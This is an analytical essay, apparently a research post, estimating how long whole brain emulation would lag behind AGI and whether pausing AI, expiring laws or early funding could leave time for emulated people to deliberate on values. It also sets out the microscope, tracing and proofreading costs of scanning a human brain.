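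The timetable would require researchers to map the mouse brain much faster than they expect to. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years to map the mouse's circuits, after hundreds of scientists took six years to map the fly's. The timetable allows two to four months to scan a mouse brain, emulate it and check its behaviour. Even if mapping took up all of that time, it would have to go 30 to 90 times faster than those researchers expect, or 15 to 30 times faster than Schons's more hopeful forecast of about five years. The memo's author expects mouse scanning to run alongside functionalisation, which would lower these ratios. If functionalisation took a year, mapping would have up to 16 months and would have to go about 4 to 11 times faster than these forecasts.

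The timetable also ends too early for an emulation that is supposed to deliberate, because it stops at a scanned human brain and leaves out the time needed to test the emulation. If the emulation ran at five times biological speed, observing it for one subjective year would take about two and a half months, and observing it for ten would take two years. Adding that to the seven to twenty months in the table gives a lag of between about nine months and just under four years. A cautious project might also want to emulate monkeys before people, which the memo suggests but doesn't include in the total. The total also leaves out the time regulators would need to decide whether volunteers may agree to a scan that kills them.

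### A century in a decade

Another way to estimate the lag is from how much AI would speed up science as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce at least a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. Forethought, the research group where the philosopher Will MacAskill works, cites growth in the supply of AI thinking, which is more than twentyfold each year. The forecast doesn't depend on AI improving itself. According to the paper's announcement, it should hold even if companies soon stop adding computing power and progress in algorithms slows, as long as AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers.

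Amodei similarly forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is open to even more progress in that time, because researchers can pursue many discoveries in parallel. But he is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, which would require too many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Experiments take time, and scientists have to repeat some of them to learn what they can't deduce. This is a reason to doubt the one-year timetable, even though Amodei is one of the most optimistic people writing about AI and biology.

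A rough calculation shows what these rates would mean for emulation. Amodei's range runs from five times the normal speed (50 years in ten) to twenty times (100 years in five). Suppose AGI arrives in 2028 and science speeds up at once. Dividing the remaining years in each unaided forecast by the speed-up gives the lag:

| Forecast without AGI's help | Years left after 2028 | Lag at 5× | Lag at 10× | Lag at 20× |
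|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, about 2048 (generic emulation) | 20 | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Sandberg, 2064 | 36 | 7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Neuroscientists, 2125 | 97 | 19 years | 10 years | 5 years |

Only the most favourable combination matches the one-year timetable, and the resulting emulation would not be of any particular person. If progress ran at ten times its normal speed, the forecast date for a human emulation would move from between 2048 and 2125 to between 2030 and 2038. That is still a very large change, and it removes much of the disagreement between the unaided forecasts.

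Emulation research may speed up less than the average scientific field. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects the fastest progress in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning, simulations or existing data, and slower progress where they need physical experiments, new facilities or regulatory approval. He gives the example of an ideal trial of how diet affects life expectancy, which would take 70 years because the participants have to grow old. Neuron tracing belongs with the fast fields, but testing whether a copied person develops normally over many years is somewhat like the diet trial.

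Amodei himself leaves emulation out of his forecast. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but will probably take longer than five to ten years, even with powerful AI, because of technical and social obstacles. He mentions this only in passing and gives no calculation, so it should count for less than his reasoning about biology. But if he is right, the lag would exceed most of the figures in the table.

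A lag of two to ten years fits these arguments better than a lag of one year or of several decades. This estimate depends on AI running laboratory research well, which nobody can yet confirm. If AI is good only at analysis, Schons's scepticism remains justified and the lag could be decades.

### The deadline moves as well

An AI that could bring emulation forward by decades may already have brought on the decisions that emulations were supposed to inform. The memo's timetable starts when AGI arrives, but its author removes the non-physical delays by assuming superintelligent AI. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI alone would make it feasible to lock in values for a very long time.

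This changes the formula for reflection. Let *G* be the number of years between AGI and the deadline. The emulation arrives one lag after AGI, so the date of AGI cancels out:

subjective years of reflection = speed-up × (*G* − lag)

With a speed-up of 5 and a lag of a year and a half, a deadline one year after AGI leaves no time for reflection. A deadline three years after AGI leaves 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 years of reflection. With a lag of four years and a deadline ten years after AGI, there would be 5 × 6 = 30 years. More capable AI helps only if it shortens the lag by more years than it shortens *G*, the time from AGI to the deadline.

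Advanced AI may well make emulation less likely to arrive before long-term values are settled. Emulation depends on experiments with neurons, which take months to mature, and testing long-term behaviour would add to the delay. Values could be settled by handing control of an institution to an AI with fixed goals, or by writing values into AI systems that will later build their own successors. Both take software and decisions, so they can happen quickly. MacAskill describes how fields that need physical experiments lag behind those that don't, and that difference would work against emulation.

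Slow human institutions, however, might leave a question open long enough for emulations to arrive. MacAskill expects governments to take up AI slowly, and he points out that human decision-making won't speed up to match the technology. But leaders under time pressure may instead settle questions badly. If the events of the last century had happened in ten years, MacAskill says, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the discussions, thought that with 24 hours instead of 13 days the participants would probably have acted more aggressively.

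Emulation would benefit most from a long period in which AI could run laboratories but was not much better than the best people. Amodei's forecast comes close to describing one. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, a commenter objects that he appears to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest humans for five to ten years, without explaining why progress would stop there. Amodei does expect AI to help build stronger AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when other things are in short supply. Diminishing returns would also apply to neuroscience, though. If they are strong, the deadline and emulation both come later, and if they are weak, both come sooner, so neither case guarantees such a period.

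### Holding the AI back

One possible way out is to use AI that can speed up neuroscience and little else. PATHFINDER, for example, traces neurons and has no bearing on how anyone governs, so each month it saves shortens the lag without changing *G*. Amodei cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that a narrow tool can beat decades of careful human modelling. Better tools for simulating synapses could help in the same way.

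The short timetables, however, depend mostly on AI's general abilities. An AI has to choose the next experiment, notice that a stain has failed and redesign the chemistry, and a system that can do this for brains can probably do it in many other fields. Its owner could restrict it to neuroscience, but could also change the restriction whenever a more urgent use came up, and rival companies would be under no such restriction. On the memo's figures, narrow tools built before AGI save a few months at most. They matter more if AGI is far off, since PATHFINDER helped persuade Schons that human emulation is plausible.

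Agreed restraint would do more. The companies and governments with the most capable AI would stop improving it, or at least agree not to use it for irreversible decisions, while it continued to work on emulation. This would lengthen *G* without adding to the lag, provided that their existing AI is good enough to run the research. If people want 30 years of thought from copies running at five times biological speed, they need six calendar years after emulation arrives. The restraint would therefore have to last ten years if the lag is four years, or 42 years if it is Sandberg's unaided 36. The argument that AI would deliver emulation quickly is most useful here, because it shortens the pause that people would have to agree on.

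Even so, if AGI can already make lock-in feasible, limiting AI's capabilities wouldn't be enough. The agreement would also have to cover how people use the AI they have, which is harder to verify than whether someone is training a stronger model. The memo's author sees no role for emulations without a global moratorium on AI development and thinks a moratorium is unlikely. MacAskill recommends slowing the intelligence explosion for broader reasons, chiefly that people will otherwise have too little time to think. If governments took his advice, emulations would gain time as a side effect.

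## Whether to hold the decision open for emulations

If the first tested emulation is likely to arrive some years after AGI, people who want emulations to help settle humanity's values can try to postpone the irreversible decisions, or they can fund research now so that emulation comes sooner. They can also drop the idea and rely on living people and AI. On the available estimates, postponing could gain years, while early funding would gain days or weeks. But postponing needs governments and companies to cooperate, and it is worthwhile only if emulations would reveal something that nobody could learn without them.

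### Commitments that expire

One way to postpone a decision is to make it temporary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by MacAskill, proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people actively renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted something similar, and wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living generation. MacAskill thinks expiry dates are most useful where people don't yet know what a good decision would look like, such as on the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and the governance of any national or international project to build AGI.

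Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

An expiry date directly postpones the deadline. Suppose governments adopt a rule when AGI arrives and set it to expire after 20 years, the period MacAskill uses as an example. Emulations that arrive two to ten years after AGI and run at five times biological speed would have time for 50 to 90 years of thought before the rule came up for renewal. If the rule lasted nine years, as Intelsat's interim arrangements did, they would have time for 35 years of thought if they arrived two years after AGI, and none if they arrived ten years after.

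MacAskill also suggests measuring the period in "subjective" time, so that a law lapses after computers have done a certain amount of work. As computing grew, this would leave less time for emulations to arrive. If legislators set the limit at 20 years of computing at the present rate, and the world's computing doubled every year, the law would lapse in about four years. Emulations that took five years to arrive would miss the vote, and could contribute only if legislators had renewed the law for another limited term.

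An expiry date also doesn't undo what people do while the rule lasts. If a temporary law lets companies claim the solar system's resources, they will still hold those resources after it lapses. MacAskill therefore wants restrictions on the claims themselves. Governments could agree now on limits that take effect only once an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI very rapidly improves AI) has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. He warns that he hasn't vetted his proposals deeply and expects many of them to be misguided or even harmful.

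### Slowing AI down

Slowing the intelligence explosion would postpone many decisions at once. MacAskill suggests that a country with a clear lead could keep humans involved in AI research and choose not to pool its companies' computers. Pooling them would roughly triple the computing available for the largest training runs. Governments could also require safety tests for any AI that companies use to develop AI, or agree to limit how many chips or power stations each country builds in a year.

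He is pessimistic because a country that had promised to go slowly might secretly speed up and overtake its rival before the rival noticed, and because laws against faster software are hard to enforce. But he thinks most leaders, including those of the United States and China, would dislike an economy that doubles every six months, because it would threaten their own positions. He also expects spying to expose cheating fairly quickly, which gives each side a reason to keep its word.

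A slowdown led by a single country or project could leave one organisation with enormous power, and that organisation might fix its own values long before an emulation was ready. MacAskill prefers versions that spread power across several companies or a coalition of democracies. Spreading power is essential for emulated deliberation, because extra time doesn't help if the people who control it have already decided which values to adopt.

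The slowdowns that AI companies have discussed are much shorter than the likely lag. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope of gaining "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

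Amodei wants the extra time for making AI safe, and it would come before AI becomes critically capable. This timing doesn't help emulations, because delaying AGI by two years would probably delay both the deadline and the first emulation by about two years, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged. Living people would gain two years of deliberation, and neuroscientists two years of ordinary progress. If the same two years came after AGI, they would push back the deadline without lengthening the lag between AGI and the first emulation. If the deadline would otherwise fall one year after AGI, the copies would then have 5 × (3 − 2) = 5 years of thought with a two-year lag, but still none with a four-year lag.

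Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, followed this with principles for legislation and some voluntary steps. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the most concrete of these, which is that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later ones. Häggström calls the offer inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. The six waits would total 84 days, against a lag that probably runs to years. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a first small step, and Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents his principles for legislation as a floor.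 Neither the wait nor the principles rule out a longer delay.

The AI Futures Project wants a far longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and resume it slowly only if negotiations failed. Like Amodei, he wants the time to learn how to align AI. But a slowdown of many years would also be long enough to develop emulations, if enough of it came after AI could run the neuroscience.

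Governments have not embraced even the shorter version. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a September commentary by Alberto, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

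### A pause that might collapse

Any pause could end before emulations are ready. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder uses a simple model of this risk to work out how much getting emulations slightly sooner would help. The model assumes that a global moratorium on AI development has a constant risk *h* of collapsing each month, and that emulations take *T* months to build once the moratorium begins.

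The chance that the moratorium lasts *T* months is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. Now suppose that earlier research brings emulations forward by *D* months. This changes the outcome only if the moratorium collapses in the short interval between the earlier arrival date and the later one. The chance of a collapse within *D* months is about *h* × *D* when *D* is small, so:

gain ≈ h × D × e^(−hT)

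If *h* is tiny, the moratorium will almost certainly hold until emulations arrive anyway. If *h* is large, it will almost certainly collapse before they arrive at either date. The gain is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, which means that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as emulations take to build. Djbinder sets *T* at 12 months and *D* at 0.3 months, which gives a maximum of

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.009

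or about 0.9 per cent. The gain is smaller for moratoriums that are much more or much less stable:

| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from emulations 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5% | 0.4% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

Nobody would know the true risk in advance, so djbinder takes 0.3 per cent as a more realistic figure.

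The risk probably would not stay constant. Cheaper computing would let more groups train dangerous models, so a moratorium might become harder to enforce each year. If the monthly risk rose steadily from 1 per cent to 10 per cent over the 12 months, the moratorium would have about a 52 per cent chance of lasting until emulations arrived, and the gain would be about 1.6 per cent. The 0.9 per cent maximum applies only if the risk is constant. The risk can also fall over time as governments build up inspections and trust, in which case it would matter less if emulations arrived slightly sooner.

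The 12 months are probably too short as well. The gain in the chance of success is at most about 37 per cent of *D*/*T*, the fraction of the building time that the earlier work saves. Saving 0.3 months from a four-year project therefore raises the chance by at most about 0.2 per cent. The model also assumes AI that can run the research during the moratorium. If governments stopped AI development before that point, *T* could be decades.

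The model's most important simplification for deliberation is that it treats the arrival of emulations as success. If emulations arrive after a year, need 30 years of thought and run at five times biological speed, they need another six calendar years, so the moratorium has to last seven years in all. A moratorium with an average length of 12 months has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting that long. Even at the constant risk of collapse that makes the gain largest, having emulations 0.3 months sooner adds about 0.13 percentage points to the chance of finishing the deliberation.

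Unfinished thinking may still be worth something, and one can count the expected years of thought instead. With a constant risk this is

expected years of thought = speed-up × e^(−hT) / h

where the last term, 1/*h*, is the average length of the moratorium in years. If that length is seven years, the copies can expect about 30 years of thought, although there is a 13 per cent chance that the moratorium collapses before they exist. Getting emulations 0.3 months sooner adds about 1.3 months of thought. Raising the moratorium's average length from seven years to eight adds about five years. Anyone who wants emulations to take part in the decision should therefore care much more about how durable a moratorium is than about a few weeks' head start.

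### What early money buys

The 0.3 months come from djbinder's estimate of what $100 million would achieve if someone spent it on emulation research before AGI. Djbinder first guesses how much time all the research done before AGI would save afterwards, and then gives the $100 million a share of the credit in proportion to its share of the spending:

| Years until AGI | Total spending on emulation before AGI | Share from the $100 million | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
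|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The last column hardly changes because, if AGI arrives later, the field has more time to produce something useful but also gets more money from other people. Returns diminish quickly as the sum grows. On the same assumptions, $10 million saves 0.15 months and $1 billion saves 0.5 months.

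These numbers are small because djbinder expects functionalisation to determine how long emulation takes after AGI, and thinks researchers can do little of it beforehand. Scanning mice and building microscopes could happen at the same time as functionalisation, so finishing them early would not make emulation arrive sooner. The field also could not absorb a lot of money quickly, because fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation and new laboratories take years to build and staff.

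The estimate looks too low if AI is good at analysis but poor at laboratory work, because people would then have to do most of the experiments themselves and early research would keep its value. If the lag is ten years and early research shortens it by one, the maximum gain in the pause model is about 3.7 per cent, four times the original figure. Djbinder also accepts that spending on the scale of today's AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but considers such spending unlikely before AGI.

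To judge whether the money is well spent, djbinder multiplies the 0.3 per cent by a 10 per cent chance that emulations are useful in principle, a 10 per cent chance that the world could then agree on a moratorium, and a ten-percentage-point cut in the risk of existential catastrophe if both hold. The result is that $100 million reduces the risk by about three in a million, which djbinder considers probably too little to justify the cost. The last three factors are guesses about using emulations to protect against dangerous AI, and someone who mainly wants humanity to choose its values well would replace them. The time saved, which is the weaker part of the case for spending early, is the same for both purposes.

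### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Some opponents of emulation research think that hastening it would do harm, because researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain before they can emulate a whole one. They might, for example, reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron over long periods or the rules by which one region learns. If these partial results are powerful, AI companies will use them, and if they aren't, the project is still far from a human emulation. So the opponents think the research does harm until it fully succeeds, which it probably won't. A secret project might avoid this, but they doubt that one big enough to finish could keep its results from leaking for so many years.

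Their second worry about shortcuts is that researchers who can't measure some part of the brain may train a neural network to fill the gap. It is easier to train such a network to be useful than to make it work like the part it replaces. The resulting emulation could behave like a person for half a minute and then become less human, while showing AI developers how to build more capable systems.

Djbinder estimates the size of the effect from history. Of the important ideas in deep learning, neuroscience strongly influenced two, the original concept of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. It had little or no part in most of the others, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. Djbinder guesses that neuroscience now accounts for about 3 per cent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of what the world spends each year on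 the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Then:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The range of 0.2 to 4 days allows for the possibility that AI progress stalls and that only the brain can supply the missing idea. In Djbinder's generous version of this, there is a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, which raises neuroscience's contribution from 3 to 10 per cent.

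The opponents could fairly reply that emulation researchers, unlike most neuroscientists, look specifically for the mechanisms that make people intelligent. Koene supports the research partly for that reason. An average over past discoveries may therefore underestimate the danger. But even ten times djbinder's central figure would be only about eight days.

If AGI came slightly earlier, say by a day, it would also hardly matter to emulations, because the deadline would probably come earlier by the same amount. Living people would lose a day to prepare. Emulations would lose more if lessons from the brain made AI improve faster after AGI, because that would shorten the time between AGI and the deadline.

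Some emulation research is more likely than the rest to help AI developers. Some people who worry about this make an exception for connectomics, because a wiring map by itself doesn't reveal how the brain learns. Unfortunately, that is what emulation research still lacks, so the work that could save the most time is also the most likely to help AI developers.

Neuroscience might also be useful before anyone completes an emulation. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that high-bandwidth connections between brains and computers could arrive much earlier and might help align AI. This could justify some of the spending even if emulations come too late.

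### Deciding with living people and AI

Postponing the decision and hastening emulation are both worthwhile only if emulations have something to add. Djbinder doubts that they do, at least in the early years of advanced AI. Language models trained on human writing already contain a detailed picture of what people value. Researchers can also interview, survey and run experiments on living people without the fatal scan that emulation requires. If neuroscience reveals something useful about how the brain forms values, it will probably do so long before anyone finishes an emulation. A single emulation might also be unrepresentative, since people's values differ, and each additional one requires another volunteer to die.

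None of these sources can show what people would value after decades of reflection, but djbinder thinks it would be hard to learn this from an emulation too, because long reflection is the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up and validate. This argument is strong for the first few years after AGI, but weaker if a moratorium lasts long enough for proper tests.

People could instead ask AI to help them reflect on their values. Forethought's essay argues that human decision-makers will probably rely on AI advice during an intelligence explosion, and that an AI adviser with good moral character could push back on narrow self-interest and gently encourage better aims. This would not require brain scanning and could start at once.

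Such an adviser would have to be good at moral philosophy, though, and willing to admit what it doesn't know. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* casts doubt on whether one system can be both aligned and good at philosophy. Aligning AI seems to require a correct understanding of what values are, but metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are about and whether any are true, has no settled answers, so uncertainty currently appears to be the right attitude. The post presents this as a recent realisation and leaves open how much weight to give it.

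### Whether someone has to run the person

The strongest reply to djbinder comes from a debate about aligning AI by training it to imitate one particular human, without scanning a brain. Cole Wyeth, who proposes this in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (LessWrong, 2025), thinks there is a decent chance that, for nearly all humans, a perfectly aligned successor would have to be an emulation.

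In the comments, Wei Dai, who had written about metaethics for the forum, asked why. People start with a mixture of emotions, drives, vague intuitions and circular preferences, and an AI needs something more definite to act on a person's values. One possibility, Dai wrote, is that there are facts about the right way to turn this mixture into definite preferences, even if there are no facts about what everyone should value. An AI could then in principle discover those facts and apply them to anyone. The other possibility is that there are no such facts, and a person can only think about what to want until she makes up her mind, in a way that depends on her own psychology. In that case, Dai suggested, the only way to build a successor that shares her values would be to run her as an emulation.

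Wyeth thought the second possibility was basically right. He added that someone's values may be about as complex as her whole mind, so nobody could evaluate them exactly without running that mind. On this view, a survey can't replace the copy, because the answer doesn't exist until someone does the thinking.

Dai pointed out that the conclusion reverses if the facts do exist, because many people, and therefore many emulations, might lack the ability or interest to do the philosophy needed to find them. He objected to resting any plan on one metaethical theory when philosophers disagree so much and are unlikely to agree in time. Wyeth answered that his plan doesn't depend on the theory, since copies who couldn't work out their own values could build an AI to help them once the immediate danger from AI had passed.

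Dai's argument supports using emulations only when the deadline is too close for living people to finish reflecting. If only a person's own reflection can settle what she values, a living person can do that reflection as well as a copy, though more slowly. Not every copy would be adequate, either. The imitations Wyeth proposes might arrive sooner than scanned emulations, but they would only be simulations. Dai doubted that current machine learning could make such a model reliable in situations unlike its training, and decades of new moral thinking would be such a situation.

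Emulations would offer evidence that living people can't. Wyeth wasn't sure that a person's values always settle on a single answer, and suspected that the result depends on the person's environment. Researchers could test this by starting several identical copies of an emulation, giving them the same arguments in different orders, and comparing their conclusions. Agreement would be some reason to trust the answer, while disagreement would be a reason not to make any one copy's conclusions permanent.

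Dai preferred to pause AI for at least several decades, improve human intelligence, and then build AI that is good at philosophy. He considered uploading carefully chosen people somewhat acceptable but much scarier, because power might corrupt them and because people chosen for philosophical skill would not represent humanity. Atheists, for example, would probably be heavily overrepresented. Wyeth liked the idea of a long pause but didn't think it could last, since governments would need ever stricter controls as computing became cheaper.

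Some questions can stay open without such a pause. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or owns anything there. He thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance, because few people expect it to matter soon. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and the clause would leave their use undecided whether emulations take two years to arrive or fifty.

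## How long it would take to scan a human brain

Whether emulations arrive two years after AGI or fifty depends partly on how quickly anyone could scan a whole human brain. The largest piece of brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and a human brain is roughly 1.2 million times bigger. One of today's microscopes, running without a break, would take hundreds of thousands of years to scan a whole brain. Engineers could plausibly build faster microscopes that might cut this to about 16,000 years. A well-funded project might then finish in a year by running about 16,000 of them at once, but only if software can trace neurons with almost no human help.

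### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Technicians preserve a brain by pumping chemicals through it as the animal dies. They then take it out and cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick, so that stains can soak in and many machines can work on different slabs at the same time.

For electron microscopy, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes stand out. They then cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and an electron beam passes through each section or scans its surface. The images are sharp enough to show individual synapses, but they show little of the tissue's chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has.

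Expansion microscopy instead swells a thin piece of tissue in a gel, and often in a second one. A light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 250 nanometres, but in tissue swollen to 16 times its original width, that distance corresponds to only about 16 nanometres of the original tissue. Fluorescent antibodies also reveal some of the tissue's chemistry.

The software that traces neurons through the images makes two kinds of mistake, breaking one neuron into pieces or joining two neurons together. Even very rare mistakes add up. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's signals) one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. Suppose, for illustration, that the software has one chance in 100,000 of losing the axon at each image. The chance that it follows the axon all the way is

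(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.61

For an axon one centimetre long, it is less than 1 per cent. Some human axons run from the brain to the lower spine.

### Why the scan destroys the brain

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers want each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to cover only 10 to 20 nanometres. Light microscopes are more than ten times too coarse for that unless the tissue is swollen first, which can't be done to living tissue. Electron microscopes need thin sections or a freshly cut surface. X-rays can image tissue several millimetres thick at a resolution approaching 30 nanometres, but the radiation damages the tissue. The researchers who first resolved single synapses this way cooled their sample to very low temperatures and used a radiation-resistant resin.

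A project would therefore get one attempt with each volunteer, so the choice of microscope matters. Some electron microscopes cut or burn away each surface after imaging it, so technicians can't go back if an image is spoiled. With others, technicians keep the sections on tape or a silicon wafer and can image them again.

However, a volunteer's preserved brain could stay in storage for years until scanning became affordable. Storing brains early wouldn't make the first emulation arrive sooner, but it would let people who die before the microscopes are ready take part. These volunteers would be relying on the preservation chemicals to keep every detail that later proves important.

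### Counting scope-years

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres each. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams and sustain 100 to 200 million voxels a second. At the higher speed, a mouse brain would take

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 80 scope-years

so 20 microscopes would need about four years. Nobody has done this. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 scope-years.

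That figure is favourable, and it doubles at the lower speed. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate of 20 microscopes running for five years gives 100 scope-years for the mouse and 240,000 for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues scale up from a project at the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, and arrive at 40 to 50 microscopes running for five years to scan a mouse brain, which would mean roughly 500,000 to 600,000 scope-years for a human. But a 91-beam microscope can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, about 18 times the speed assumed in the 80 scope-year estimate. Downtime and changing samples account for the difference, so better automation could save a lot of time.

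The most detailed expansion method so far, called LICONN, imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours with a standard microscope. That is about 1.3 cubic millimetres per scope-year, or roughly 900,000 scope-years for a human brain. A faster instrument called ExA-SPIM records 946 million voxels a second, about 56 times as many as LICONN's 17 million. If it could work at LICONN's resolution, the human brain would take

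900,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000 scope-years

| Method | Mouse brain | Human brain | Largest mammalian sample at this resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 80 scope-years | 190,000 scope-years | About 1 mm³, using several kinds of electron microscope |
| Expansion, LICONN as demonstrated | 370 scope-years | 900,000 scope-years | 0.001 mm³ |
| Expansion, with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM's | 7 scope-years | 16,000 scope-years | None |

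The last row combines two machines' strengths, and nobody has yet shown that one microscope can have both. ExA-SPIM has imaged whole mouse brains in a day for each colour, but at a resolution at least 12 times coarser than LICONN's in every direction. A new lens should narrow the gap to between 2.5 and 7.5 times across the image. The figure of 16,000 also depends on the microscopes never stopping and on one pass being enough. If technicians had to stain and image the tissue four times to see all the proteins they wanted, the total would be 64,000. LICONN's developers have found a partial way round this by training software to predict where certain synaptic proteins are from the structural image alone.

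Expansion also increases the volume to be scanned, because tissue that becomes 16 times as wide has 4,096 times the volume. A whole human brain would swell to about five cubic metres. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) proposes using X-rays, which can image a thick block quickly. In the experiment, expanded tissue stained with gold had enough contrast to show cell bodies, but not the fine branches that make up the wiring. The method would also have to work at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces X-rays strong enough for fast imaging.

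Some synchrotrons already image a cubic millimetre of brain a minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years on a single beamline. At that speed, their voxels are 300 nanometres wide, each 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre voxel, so synapses don't show up. X-rays could eventually beat every figure in the table, but it's too early to change any forecast because of them.

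### Checking the tracing

Until recently, proofreading was the largest cost. The Wellcome Trust's estimate of $7 to $21 billion for a mouse works out at $100 to $300 for each of its 70 million neurons. In small animals, the cost of mapping a neuron from start to finish has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100. Asimov Press gives the $100 figure for small animals such as fruit flies, and Zanichelli and colleagues give it for larval zebrafish.

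Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches. Checking just the local branches of one neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. Checking newer images of the mouse hippocampus takes only a fifth of the work, which suggests about $80 per neuron. PATHFINDER's eightyfold saving would cut the original $400 to about $5 if its results carry over to other data, which researchers still need to confirm.

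Even that isn't nearly enough for a human brain. PATHFINDER makes it possible to check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres:

1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 18 billion hours

That is about nine million people working full time for a year, which would cost about $180 billion. A second improvement as large as PATHFINDER's would cut the cost to about $2 billion.

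Such an improvement is quite likely, even without AGI. Each neuron that people check becomes training data for the next version of the software. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that adding artificial neurons to the training data has already made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate. But they say that people still need years to check and label a single fruit fly brain.

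E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses deliver genes for 18 marker proteins into the living brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. After expanding the tissue, technicians stain it repeatedly to read the combinations, which work as barcodes. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron even when hundreds of micrometres of tissue between them are missing or damaged. In a piece of mouse hippocampus of about 0.01 cubic millimetres, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single colour.

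The barcodes are harder to use in people. Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, allow 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations, but a human brain has 86 billion neurons, so software would also need to use position. With 25 proteins, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, which they think compares favourably with the errors in electron microscopy. Delivery is a bigger problem. A recent virus injected into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells, and a volunteer would have to receive it while alive, so brains already in storage couldn't be barcoded this way. For the first human scan, better tracing software seems more likely to work.

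### Four billion dollars or a hundred billion

The lowest estimates for a human scan, about $4 billion, cover little more than the microscopes, leaving out staff, chemicals, buildings, data storage and proofreading. An ExA-SPIM instrument costs $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 of them would cost $2.8 to $4 billion. These estimates depend on a sharper microscope costing no more than today's coarser one.

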